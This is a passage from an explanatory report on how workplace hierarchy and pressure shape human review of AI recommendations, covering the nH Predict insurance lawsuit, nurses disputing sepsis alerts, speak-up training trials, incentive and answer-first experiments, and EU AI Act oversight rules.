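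A doctor's final approval might not solve this problem. If the coordinator leaves out her doubts or describes the patient as nearly ready to go home, the doctor can review the file carefully and still miss the best argument for a longer stay.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, said that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (quoted in Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the companies deny both paragraphs of the complaint that describe pressure on employees. Neither side's statements in these documents are proof. The patients introduce one of the two paragraphs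 with "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but doesn't claim to know at first hand.

| Claim | Who makes it | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion | The patients | UnitedHealth admits it |
| Managers set a target of staying within 1% of the prediction | The patients, citing STAT | UnitedHealth denies it |
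| The company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from predictions | The patients, citing STAT | UnitedHealth denies it |
| nH Predict determines coverage | The patients | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | US Senate investigators | A judge cited it as a reason to order disclosure |

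The Senate figure is consistent with pressure on staff but isn't proof of it. Denials would also rise if employees trusted the predictions or if the company had adopted stricter criteria.

A second lawsuit, *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2024), makes the same allegations about targets and discipline at Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict. Both complaints draw on STAT's reporting, so the second may add little independent evidence.

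Better evidence may come from the companies' files. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the search for evidence, at first, to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused and allowed a wider search.

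The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) is especially relevant to social pressure because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. UnitedHealth had produced documents about the medical directors and argued that the request covered too many other employees. The court agreed that the patients weren't entitled to every naviHealth employee's disciplinary record, but thought the coordinators' records were directly relevant.

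Those records start before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so they may show whether the company changed how it judged its staff. The most informative comparison would be between coordinators who often departed from the predictions and coordinators with similar patients who rarely did. If the first group had worse appraisals even when their patients clearly needed longer stays, that would be strong evidence that the tool was more than a guide.

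The original deadline for these documents was 30 March. UnitedHealth's lawyers said they needed longer because some records were almost nine years old, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave them another month. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

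That date may be pushed back. At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins allowed the companies to amend their answer, gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). No court has yet found that naviHealth punished anyone for departing from a prediction.

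### Nurses who disagreed with an alert

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, so many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

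Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

Hart had examined the patient, while the charge nurse was relying on the alert and the protocol. She outranked him, and the physician outranked them both. Hart refused outright rather than softening his challenge, so the charge nurse could get the fluids started only by overruling him or finding somebody else to do it. Yet the disagreement was resolved only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. Otherwise, Hart would have had to go and find one while defying an order, with a very sick patient waiting.

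This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The alert may have been right about sepsis, in which case the mistake was to apply the standard treatment to a patient with failing kidneys, which a more accurate alert wouldn't have prevented.

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) reports the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis in California, who got an alert flagging one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe thought the alert was mistaken because the patient had leukaemia, which can also cause abnormal blood counts. But she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She took the blood sample the protocol called for, and by her account the alert was false.

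Beebe had some reason to comply. A blood test carries some risk for a cancer patient, but missing sepsis can be fatal, so the test may be worth doing even if the nurse is fairly sure that the alert is wrong. Following Hart's order, however, could have caused serious harm. A rule that tells nurses to follow every alert unless a doctor agrees they can ignore it treats the two cases alike. Such a rule may be reasonable for low-risk precautions, but it is much more dangerous when the alert calls for a risky treatment.

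If the hospital disciplines nurses for wrongly overriding an alert but not for wrongly following one, the threat of discipline is also lopsided in the way McLaughlin and Spiess's model describes.

Nurses can feel pressure before a system is in use. Beebe told Scientific American that she and her colleagues asked how well BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, would work on different body types and how fast they would have to respond to its alerts. She felt that asking made people see them as resistant to technology. This is an image concern, although it was about questioning a new system rather than overriding a particular recommendation. As a union representative, Beebe also had a way to object that most nurses lack, because the union's contract entitled her to a formal discussion with management.

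UC Davis stopped using BioButton after a pilot of about a year because, the hospital says, the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Beebe gives a stronger reason, that nurses were noticing deterioration faster than the device was. The nurses' doubts therefore seem to have been reasonable, though it isn't clear that voicing them affected the decision.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams. Mitchell had to check the AI's warnings whether or not he believed them, and these required checks took time from patients whom staff already knew to be at high risk.

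### Interviews with screeners and doctors

Dramatic incidents like Hart's can misrepresent ordinary work, so it helps to ask people how they usually treat an AI's advice. Researchers have done this at the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Fogliato and colleagues studied the effects of faulty risk scores. For the algorithm's highest scores, the county's system requires an investigation unless a supervisor makes an exception. A screener who thinks such a score is wrong therefore has to persuade someone more senior.

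For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed child welfare workers. They found that organisational pressures and incentives influenced how much workers relied on the tool's score. So did the workers' knowledge of the family's circumstances, their beliefs about what the tool could do, and their sense that it was predicting something other than what they were trying to decide. The interviews are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they can't show how many decisions it changed.

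Screeners at a county child welfare hotline evidently still disagreed with its algorithm. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of the hotline's decisions. They estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at each case as a whole and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.

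A smaller racial gap is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that individual decisions were more accurate. It does show that reviewers won't necessarily accept every recommendation, even when there is a default and a supervisor's approval is required to override it. The workers knew a lot about the families and the tool, which may have helped them justify their disagreements.

Hierarchy can also make people reject an AI's advice. In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, Huang, George and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 doctors in Singapore and 30 in India about a possible AI system for choosing antibiotics. A junior doctor in Singapore said that if a senior clinician doesn't want to follow the system's recommendation, "you as a junior do not have a choice you just follow". The doctor added that the senior makes the final decision and carries the most legal responsibility.

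If the AI is right and the junior knows it, deferring to the senior doctor removes a correction that the system was meant to provide, because the AI's advice is followed only when the senior doctor already agrees with it. The junior's remark about responsibility resembles what the Ontario residents said after the transfusion exercise. It is perhaps even easier to believe when a senior colleague actually bears more of the legal risk.

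A senior consultant in the same study had the opposite worry, that juniors would use the system "without thinking, without reasoning". Both could be true of the same junior doctor, who might accept whatever the AI recommends while on duty alone at night, then abandon the recommendation as soon as a consultant objects in the morning. The junior's own judgment would have little effect on the prescription in either case.

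But this evidence is thin. The doctors read about a hypothetical AI system in a written scenario, although those in Singapore already used a simpler program that followed fixed rules. The junior doctor was describing what happens when a senior rejects the system's advice, so we can only guess that the same junior would also give way to a senior who accepts bad advice. Few doctors in the study were as junior, and this is the only one Huang and colleagues quote on following a senior.

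Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, studied the authority, time and information that reviewers have when checking AI output. They analysed 64 public Reddit discussions containing 2,848 comments, mostly from nursing and other healthcare forums. One group of discussions was about sending patients home, including newborn babies leaving intensive care, and a smaller group was about AI systems that write clinical notes. The researchers compared the two groups to work out what could go wrong if a hospital used AI to discharge a baby, though they never observed anyone doing so.

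The term *oversight asymmetry* means that a particular person has to check an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. Deciding whether a baby is ready to go home from hospital is a useful example because nobody has all the relevant knowledge. Doctors know about the treatment, a bedside nurse may know that the baby feeds badly, and only the parents may know whether they can manage the equipment. An AI-written summary could read smoothly but leave out the feeding problem, and a nurse who signed it at the end of a busy shift might have no way to know that anything was missing.

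Some contributors couldn't make the final decision themselves but could take a problem to someone who would act on it. Atiku and colleagues counted this as shared oversight that worked, rather than a failure. By that standard, Hart's position was better than his rank suggests, but only because the physician overheard him arguing, and a hospital can't rely on that happening.

The discussions about AI notes also suggest how management might create time pressure. Contributors said that AI made drafting faster but that they still had to check the sources and correct mistakes. In two discussions, people predicted that employers would respond to the faster drafting by giving them more work. If an employer counts the time saved on drafting before anyone has measured how long checking takes, a nurse who checks properly will look slow. That could pressure her to check less, even if her manager never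 discourages checking.

These comments came from pseudonymous accounts, and the researchers couldn't verify what the contributors said about their workplaces. The main evidence about AI notes came from only four discussions. The study is more useful for identifying things to look for than for estimating how often they occur.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Like the known frauds that impersonate a boss, these cases leave out most of the checks that worked. If Cranford had looked up the citations and removed them, there would have been no sanctions order. Collecting more court cases doesn't fix this problem, because they are all selected in the same way.

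A calculation with invented numbers shows how overrepresented failures can be among publicly known cases. Suppose that deference to a superior causes 1% of checks to fail, and that one in 100 of those failures becomes public, compared with one in 100,000 successful checks. A million checks would include 10,000 failures and 990,000 successes. The public would hear about 100 of the failures and about ten of the successes, so roughly 91% of the known cases would be failures. If deference caused 10% of checks to fail instead, the figure would be about 99%, so a tenfold difference in the failure rate would barely change the mix of cases in the news.

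The patients in the naviHealth lawsuit allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which UnitedHealth denies. Potter explains that the figure is based on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. Even if that share is correct, it wouldn't be the error rate for all denials, because the patients who appeal may be those with the strongest cases.

The patients say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the research they cite covers plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and the lawsuit is about Medicare Advantage. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance in 2023, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals.

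Out of 1,000 such refusals, then, patients would appeal about 120 and win at least 96. Nobody reviewed the other 880. The error rate would be as low as about 10% if all of those were correct, and about 98% if all were wrong. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the appeals alone can't show where. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the original reviewer made a mistake, since the patient may have supplied new evidence. And these figures cover the whole industry, including decisions that involved no algorithm.

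Personal accounts are also selective, because frightened people are less likely to talk to reporters. Beebe was a union representative, and Hart had already shown he was willing to defy an order. One expert who criticised the spread of untested systems spoke to Scientific American only anonymously, for fear of professional repercussions. Press stories may therefore overstate how often disputes become dramatic and understate how often people simply obey.

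A company that wants to know how often checks fail has to examine all its checks, or a random sample of them, not just those that ended badly. Morgan Lewis came close to this when it searched 330 of the Butler Snow lawyers' filings, but it counted fabricated citations, not whether anyone had checked them. To measure deference, Butler Snow would also need to record who added each citation and who checked it, and compare how often its lawyers checked a partner's additions with how often they checked a junior colleague's.

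## Trials of ways to get people to challenge their superiors

Butler Snow responded to its invented citations by promising a procedure for checking every legal authority, regardless of who added it. Hospitals have more often tried to train junior staff to object. According to *Maybe I’m not that approachable*, simulation research on silence in medical teams has focused almost exclusively on making subordinates more courageous and neglected what team leaders do to keep them quiet. But some of the largest effects in experiments have come from changing what the superior says.

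### What the training teaches

Sydor's team scored residents on a scale based on *advocacy-inquiry*, in which a person states a concern and asks about the other person's reasoning. The claims handler might tell his manager, "This letter relies on the old flood clause, and I think the new one covers this customer. Why does the old one apply?" He has told her what he thinks is wrong, so she can't mistake the question for idle curiosity. The question also gives her a chance to tell him something he doesn't know, such as that the flood happened before the new clause took effect.

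Under the *two-challenge rule*, a subordinate who objects and doesn't get a proper answer from a superior objects again. If the second objection fails too, the subordinate acts to prevent the harm or takes the problem to someone who can. The rule makes it easier to persist because repeating an objection becomes routine rather than a sign of stubbornness.

A manager who has just dismissed an objection is probably less open to the same one a minute later. If she heeded 70% of first objections but only 20% of repeats, she would heed either the first or second objection 76% of the time, compared with 91% if she heeded 70% of repeats too. The last step of the rule therefore matters most with a stubborn superior, because it gives someone else the chance to act.

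Many courses also teach CUS, which stands for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety issue". Using these words makes an objection harder to mistake for a casual comment. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* describes a 200-minute course for new nurses that includes CUS and the two-challenge rule.

### Why the training trials disagree

In *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues put anaesthesia residents through simulated cases before and after a debriefing about how to challenge colleagues. The residents challenged other physicians more after the debriefing, but some or all of the change may have come from practice, since the study compared the same people before and after. The residents were also likely to guess what the second simulation was testing because they had just discussed speaking up.

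A randomised trial of more experienced doctors found no benefit. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, studied 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. All attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, 35 before a simulated operation and 36, the control group, after it. According to the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop included role-play and a formula for objecting, and the control group had a lesson on resuscitation before the operation instead.

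During the operation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a fellow anaesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for air in a patient's vein. Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three events. With about 35 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a rise in speaking up from 50% to 80% but could easily have missed a rise to 60%.

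Friedman and colleagues got a better result with anaesthesia residents. Those who learned specific strategies for challenging a supervisor performed better in a simulated emergency than those who received only general teamwork training. This comparison was more demanding than Raemer's, because general teamwork training might itself help people speak up, whereas a lesson on resuscitation probably wouldn't.

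The trials most likely produced conflicting results because they trained different people for different problems. A resident may never have contradicted a supervisor and may not know how to begin, whereas a practising anaesthesiologist has had years to form habits. None of the three people who misbehaved in Raemer's simulation was clearly the doctor's boss, so the result is weaker evidence about fear of a superior than people might assume from the trial's title. It is better evidence that a short workshop doesn't easily change how established professionals treat one another.

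In the debriefings, the doctors' most common reasons for not speaking up included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. Knowing the other person was among both the most common obstacles and the most common aids. The doctors also said that having a formula for speaking up helped, but the workshop that taught one had no detectable effect, and, as with phishing courses, people can find a lesson sensible without acting on it.

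*Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023), a review of 11 studies, reported more encouraging results. Training improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. One possible explanation is that a prepared sentence helps nurses speak up even when they are still nervous. The finding also means that how brave nurses feel after a course is a poor measure of whether it worked. Chen and colleagues concluded that successful training needed structured content, several teaching methods and enough time, which may be another reason why a single 50-minute workshop failed.

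### What the superior says

*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) tested changing the superior's words instead of training the subordinate to object. The researchers taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it on a surgical simulator. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to a surgeon who encouraged them with remarks such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

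The surgeon later told each student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and didn't cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 30 to 75 percentage points, so even the low end is a large effect. All the students had learned the correct order beforehand, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the discouraged students knew less.

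This seems inconsistent with *Power and conflict*, in which Friedman, Hayter and colleagues found no significant difference between trainees facing a strict consultant and those facing an open one. The results may differ because Barzallo Salazar's surgeon told students directly whether he wanted to hear from them, while a consultant can be pleasant and inclusive without making clear that contradicting him is welcome.

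The experiments also set different standards for success. By Barzallo Salazar's definition, a student who held the scissors still and asked "Shouldn't we burn first?" had spoken up. On the scale used in the airway simulation, a single question earned only a middling score. Encouragement may therefore make people much more likely to raise a doubt without making them much better at pressing it. The students also had unusual power over the outcome because the surgeon needed them to make the cut, whereas a trainee watching a consultant make the mistake himself can't stop it just by holding still.

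The experiment had no surgeon who behaved neutrally, so the gap could come from the encouragement, the discouragement or both. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude that a discouraging environment reduces speaking up, but their data fit equally well with the explanation that encouragement increases it. If discouragement explains the whole gap, an employer should deal with its worst managers first, and teaching civil managers to say "Your opinion is important" would achieve little.

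A superior's manner can also affect whether people notice a mistake. In *Exposure to incivility hinders clinical performance* (2019), rudeness during a simulated crisis impaired participants' vigilance, diagnosis and communication. Yet they rated their own performance about as highly as participants who had not been treated rudely. A hospital that asked its staff whether a rude surgeon affected their work could therefore get a falsely reassuring answer.

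Some researchers have begun to work directly with superiors. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, obstetricians joined 13 simulations and deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally, which the other participants did not know was planned. Because these senior doctors already knew what was wrong, they had an unusual chance to notice when someone hinted at it. Twelve of them later discussed in interviews how leaders encourage or discourage objections.

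*Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* recommends training the person who receives an objection as much as the person who makes it. Receivers would practise managing their emotions and listening to understand the concern before answering or trying to fix it. This is a sensible way to raise *h*, the probability that a superior heeds an objection. But the recommendation comes from debriefings after a simulated patient discharge, and the study didn't test whether the training works.

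### Paying people for independent answers

An employer can also change the rewards. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Thinking Pays Off* that accepting an AI's answer takes less effort than working out one's own, so even someone who knows they are more accurate than the AI may rationally accept its answer.

Let *k* be the probability that the AI is right and *p* the probability that the person would be right after working on the problem. Let *w* be what the work costs him, and *g* the difference between what he gets for a right answer and a wrong one, all in pence. He does best for himself by accepting the AI's answer whenever

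*k* ≥ *p* − *w* / *g*.

If the effort is worth 2p to him and *g* is 20p, he accepts the AI's answer unless he is more than ten percentage points more accurate. Now add a bonus *b* for every correct answer he works out himself. The condition becomes

*k* ≥ *p* + (*b* × *p* − *w*) / *g*.

The distortion disappears when *b* = *w* / *p*. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 2.5p. A larger bonus makes him reject the AI too often.

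Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses with 180 Americans, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Each picture came with an AI's answer and a measure of its confidence. Participants could accept the answer or classify the picture themselves. The first group earned 6p for each correct answer. The other two groups earned 3p, plus a bonus for each picture they classified correctly themselves. One group could earn a 3p bonus on any picture, and the other could earn a 6p bonus only on pictures where the AI was unsure.

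| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Participants got the bonus for a correct answer even if it matched the AI's, so the scheme rewarded independent work without paying people to reject good advice for show. But it also let them choose to answer for themselves and then copy the AI. Some matching answers presumably reflected honest agreement, although participants also admitted making only a token effort to get the money.

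The bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answers less often. The evidence that the targeted bonus improved their accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report a statistically significant gain of only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison couldn't distinguish a difference that small from chance, so the result depends on a weighting method that makes the margin of error far smaller.

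People who got the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of pictures completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The slower pace could be worthwhile when a mistake is serious, but not when the main problem is a backlog.

Nobody in this experiment had a manager who disliked overrides. In Kremer's, the manager set the bonus and paid less to people who departed from the AI's advice. Fixing the bonus in advance would at least stop the manager from deciding it. The bonus might also partly compensate for the unpleasantness of disagreeing, but a few pence won't persuade someone to object if they think it could end their career.

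### Answering before seeing the advice

A reviewer who writes down his own answer first has something to compare with the AI's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. A third worked without AI. The others chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom situations. The AI advice they saw was good in six situations and misleading in the other six. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, while the other saw the advice first.

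In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random. The advice sounded professional, so a trainee had to consider the other evidence to see the mistake.

When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.91 times as high among those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). When the advice was good, their odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13). The lower odds could be due to chance, or they could mean that people who commit to an answer early become reluctant to accept a correction, as Almog's experiment suggested.

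Even a small reluctance could matter, because half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading, and most useful AI systems mislead less often. Suppose that trainees who see the advice first get 40% of the answers right when it is misleading and 80% when it is good (these percentages are invented). Applying Yan's odds, answering first would raise the 40% to about 56% and lower the 80% to about 77%. Answering first would then improve the overall result only if more than about 17% of the advice was misleading. If the apparent harm with good advice is due to chance, answering first would help at any error rate, though only slightly with a very accurate system.

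Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no overall benefit from having doctors answer first. They randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to consult an AI system before or after forming their own opinion of difficult cases. Average scores were 85% for those who consulted it before and 82% for those who consulted it after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

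The AI system's advice was probably better than Yan's deliberately flawed recommendations, since the system alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it. But Everett and colleagues also found signs that its second opinion was not independent. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis. Hiding the clinician's answer until the AI has finished its analysis would be a safer way to keep the two opinions separate.

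Neither experiment tested whether people will stand by their answer in front of a boss. A written first answer could help a claims handler show that he had a reason for his doubt before anyone pressed him. It could also embarrass him if the manager sees it and disagrees.

### Letting an AI system make the objection

Software might raise the objections that junior staff are afraid to raise. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a cautious choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. They also told the junior that the seniors' evaluation would affect his or her pay.

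Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, an AI system regularly posted its own arguments against the majority. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about these messages. The AI's regular objections were meant to hide both who disagreed and the fact that anyone in the group did.

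| Juniors' average response | No AI | AI argued for itself | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, out of 7 | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised, out of 7 | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion, out of 7 | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel made juniors feel less safe, although its purpose was to protect them. They seem to have typed more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose idea the AI posted therefore had to watch the group dismiss it, without being able to defend it openly as his own. Juniors also had to wait for the AI to post, which it did only once every eight messages.

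Anonymity made objecting less risky for the person who objected, but it also seems to have made others less likely to listen. The system might work better if a superior had to answer each objection, or if the objection came from a person with some standing. The experiment also let the AI conceal that a human held the view, which is more anonymity than a company would need. The insurer's manager could know that an employee had raised a doubt without knowing which employee it was.

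Juniors were happier when the AI made only its own arguments. One said that because the AI dissented, "I wasn't the only one who stood out", much as a truthful partner helped Asch's students. But the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time overall. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also found that AI counterarguments increased satisfaction, in 12 groups with the same mix of seniors and juniors. Its design and numbers match half of the later experiment, so it may not be independent confirmation.

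These results come from only 12 juniors in each AI arrangement. Because neither the promotion nor the contract had a correct answer, Lee and colleagues could measure how people felt and whose preference won, but not whether the AI helped a group catch an error.

### Whether any remedy lasts or prevents harm

Most of these experiments measured behaviour during or soon after the remedy, but *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed student respiratory therapists at two Canadian schools for about six months in 2022. All the students had classroom lessons that included CUS. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to also practise in an online game, which they could finish only by using CUS to persuade a doctor.

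About two weeks later, the students met an anaesthetist who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient deteriorated. To succeed, they had to challenge the anaesthetist directly three times. Of the 23 students who had played the game, 18 succeeded (78%), compared with 19 of the 27 who had not (70%). The game's true effect on the success rate could be anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 32, so the trial didn't find a benefit but couldn't rule out a useful one.

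Only 34 students returned for the second simulation about six months after the game, and the success rate was 56% in both groups. Of the 25 returning students who had succeeded the first time, nine did not succeed again. Only three of the 34 used any of the CUS words. The students' courage may have faded, but the second simulation was also a different kind of test, in which a doctor inserting a line into an artery broke the rules of sterility three times, finally taking the line out of a rubbish bin and using it.

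Students who kept quiet sometimes looked straight at the doctor using equipment from a bin and still seemed not to notice. In the debriefings, they couldn't remember the breach, though almost all could explain why it was dangerous once someone described it. They were busy with the ventilator and weren't expecting a doctor to do this. Teaching them what to say to a superior couldn't help with an error they hadn't noticed.

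Success rates differed more between the schools than between the training groups. In the first simulation, 95% of students at one school succeeded, compared with 60% at the other. When the researchers asked why, they learned that an instructor at the more successful school had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of the programme. The difference persisted in the second simulation, where 83% succeeded at the first school and 41% at the other. However, some students at the more successful school took that test in pairs, which may have made it easier to speak up.

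Long-term mentoring is a plausible remedy because it gives students repeated practice and shows them that at least one senior person welcomes objections. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They hadn't assigned students to the mentor, and the schools may have differed in other ways. The results are a good reason to run a trial of mentoring, but they don't yet prove that it works.

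Some hospitals have changed the procedure for real staff. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a formal route for nursing staff who can't reach the responsible clinician or think an order is unsafe. It would have given Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to start the fluids, a way to escalate his concern if no physician had overheard him. The pathway makes the last step of the two-challenge rule part of hospital procedure, so a nurse doesn't have to invent a way around a superior during an emergency. However, the evaluation relied on a survey, and staff can approve of a pathway without using it when a powerful doctor is involved.

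None of the trials described here showed that a remedy reduced harm to real patients or customers. Such harm is rare, so a trial would have to be very large to detect a reduction. If a subordinate's silence caused harm in one in 1,000 operations and training halved the rate, researchers would need about 47,000 operations with trained staff and another 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more if they trained whole teams together, because results from the same team aren't independent.

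## What the evidence implies for human-in-the-loop rules and designs

Employers can choose whether to adopt these remedies, but the European Union will soon require human oversight for some uses of AI. The law mainly addresses inattention among reviewers, and it is less clear what it does for reviewers who are afraid of their boss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Many of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are parts of products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. The insurance company with the flood claims would probably not have these duties, because for insurance the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. The company could still use the duties as a guide.

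The European Commission's *Article 14* (text current as of 27 July 2026) mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. It requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

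The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

Most of these duties help reviewers notice errors (*d* in the formula). The power to stop the system also helps, because a reviewer who can use it doesn't have to persuade anyone. But neither Article 14 nor the sentence on assigning reviewers mentions a manager who punishes objections. A regulator could interpret "support" to include protection from such a manager, but a company could take it to mean a technical helpline.

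Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This seems to require more independence than the primed checks that Westbrook's team saw on hospital wards. But the article doesn't forbid the second person from knowing the first one's answer, or require the two to have different bosses, so a manager whom both fear could silence them both. The rule also doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to an arrest.

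The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same dates for deployers' duties.

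One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines for technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows these standards, so they will largely determine what oversight means in practice. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Drafting them is hard because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, there is no easy way to define when oversight is effective or when a reviewer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. A company could show an inspector that every reviewer had attended a lecture on automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't reliably prevent it.

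### Whether formal authority protects a reviewer

Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers were also held back by too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on overrides. Giving advisers the authority to override an algorithm does little if their managers can forbid them to use it.

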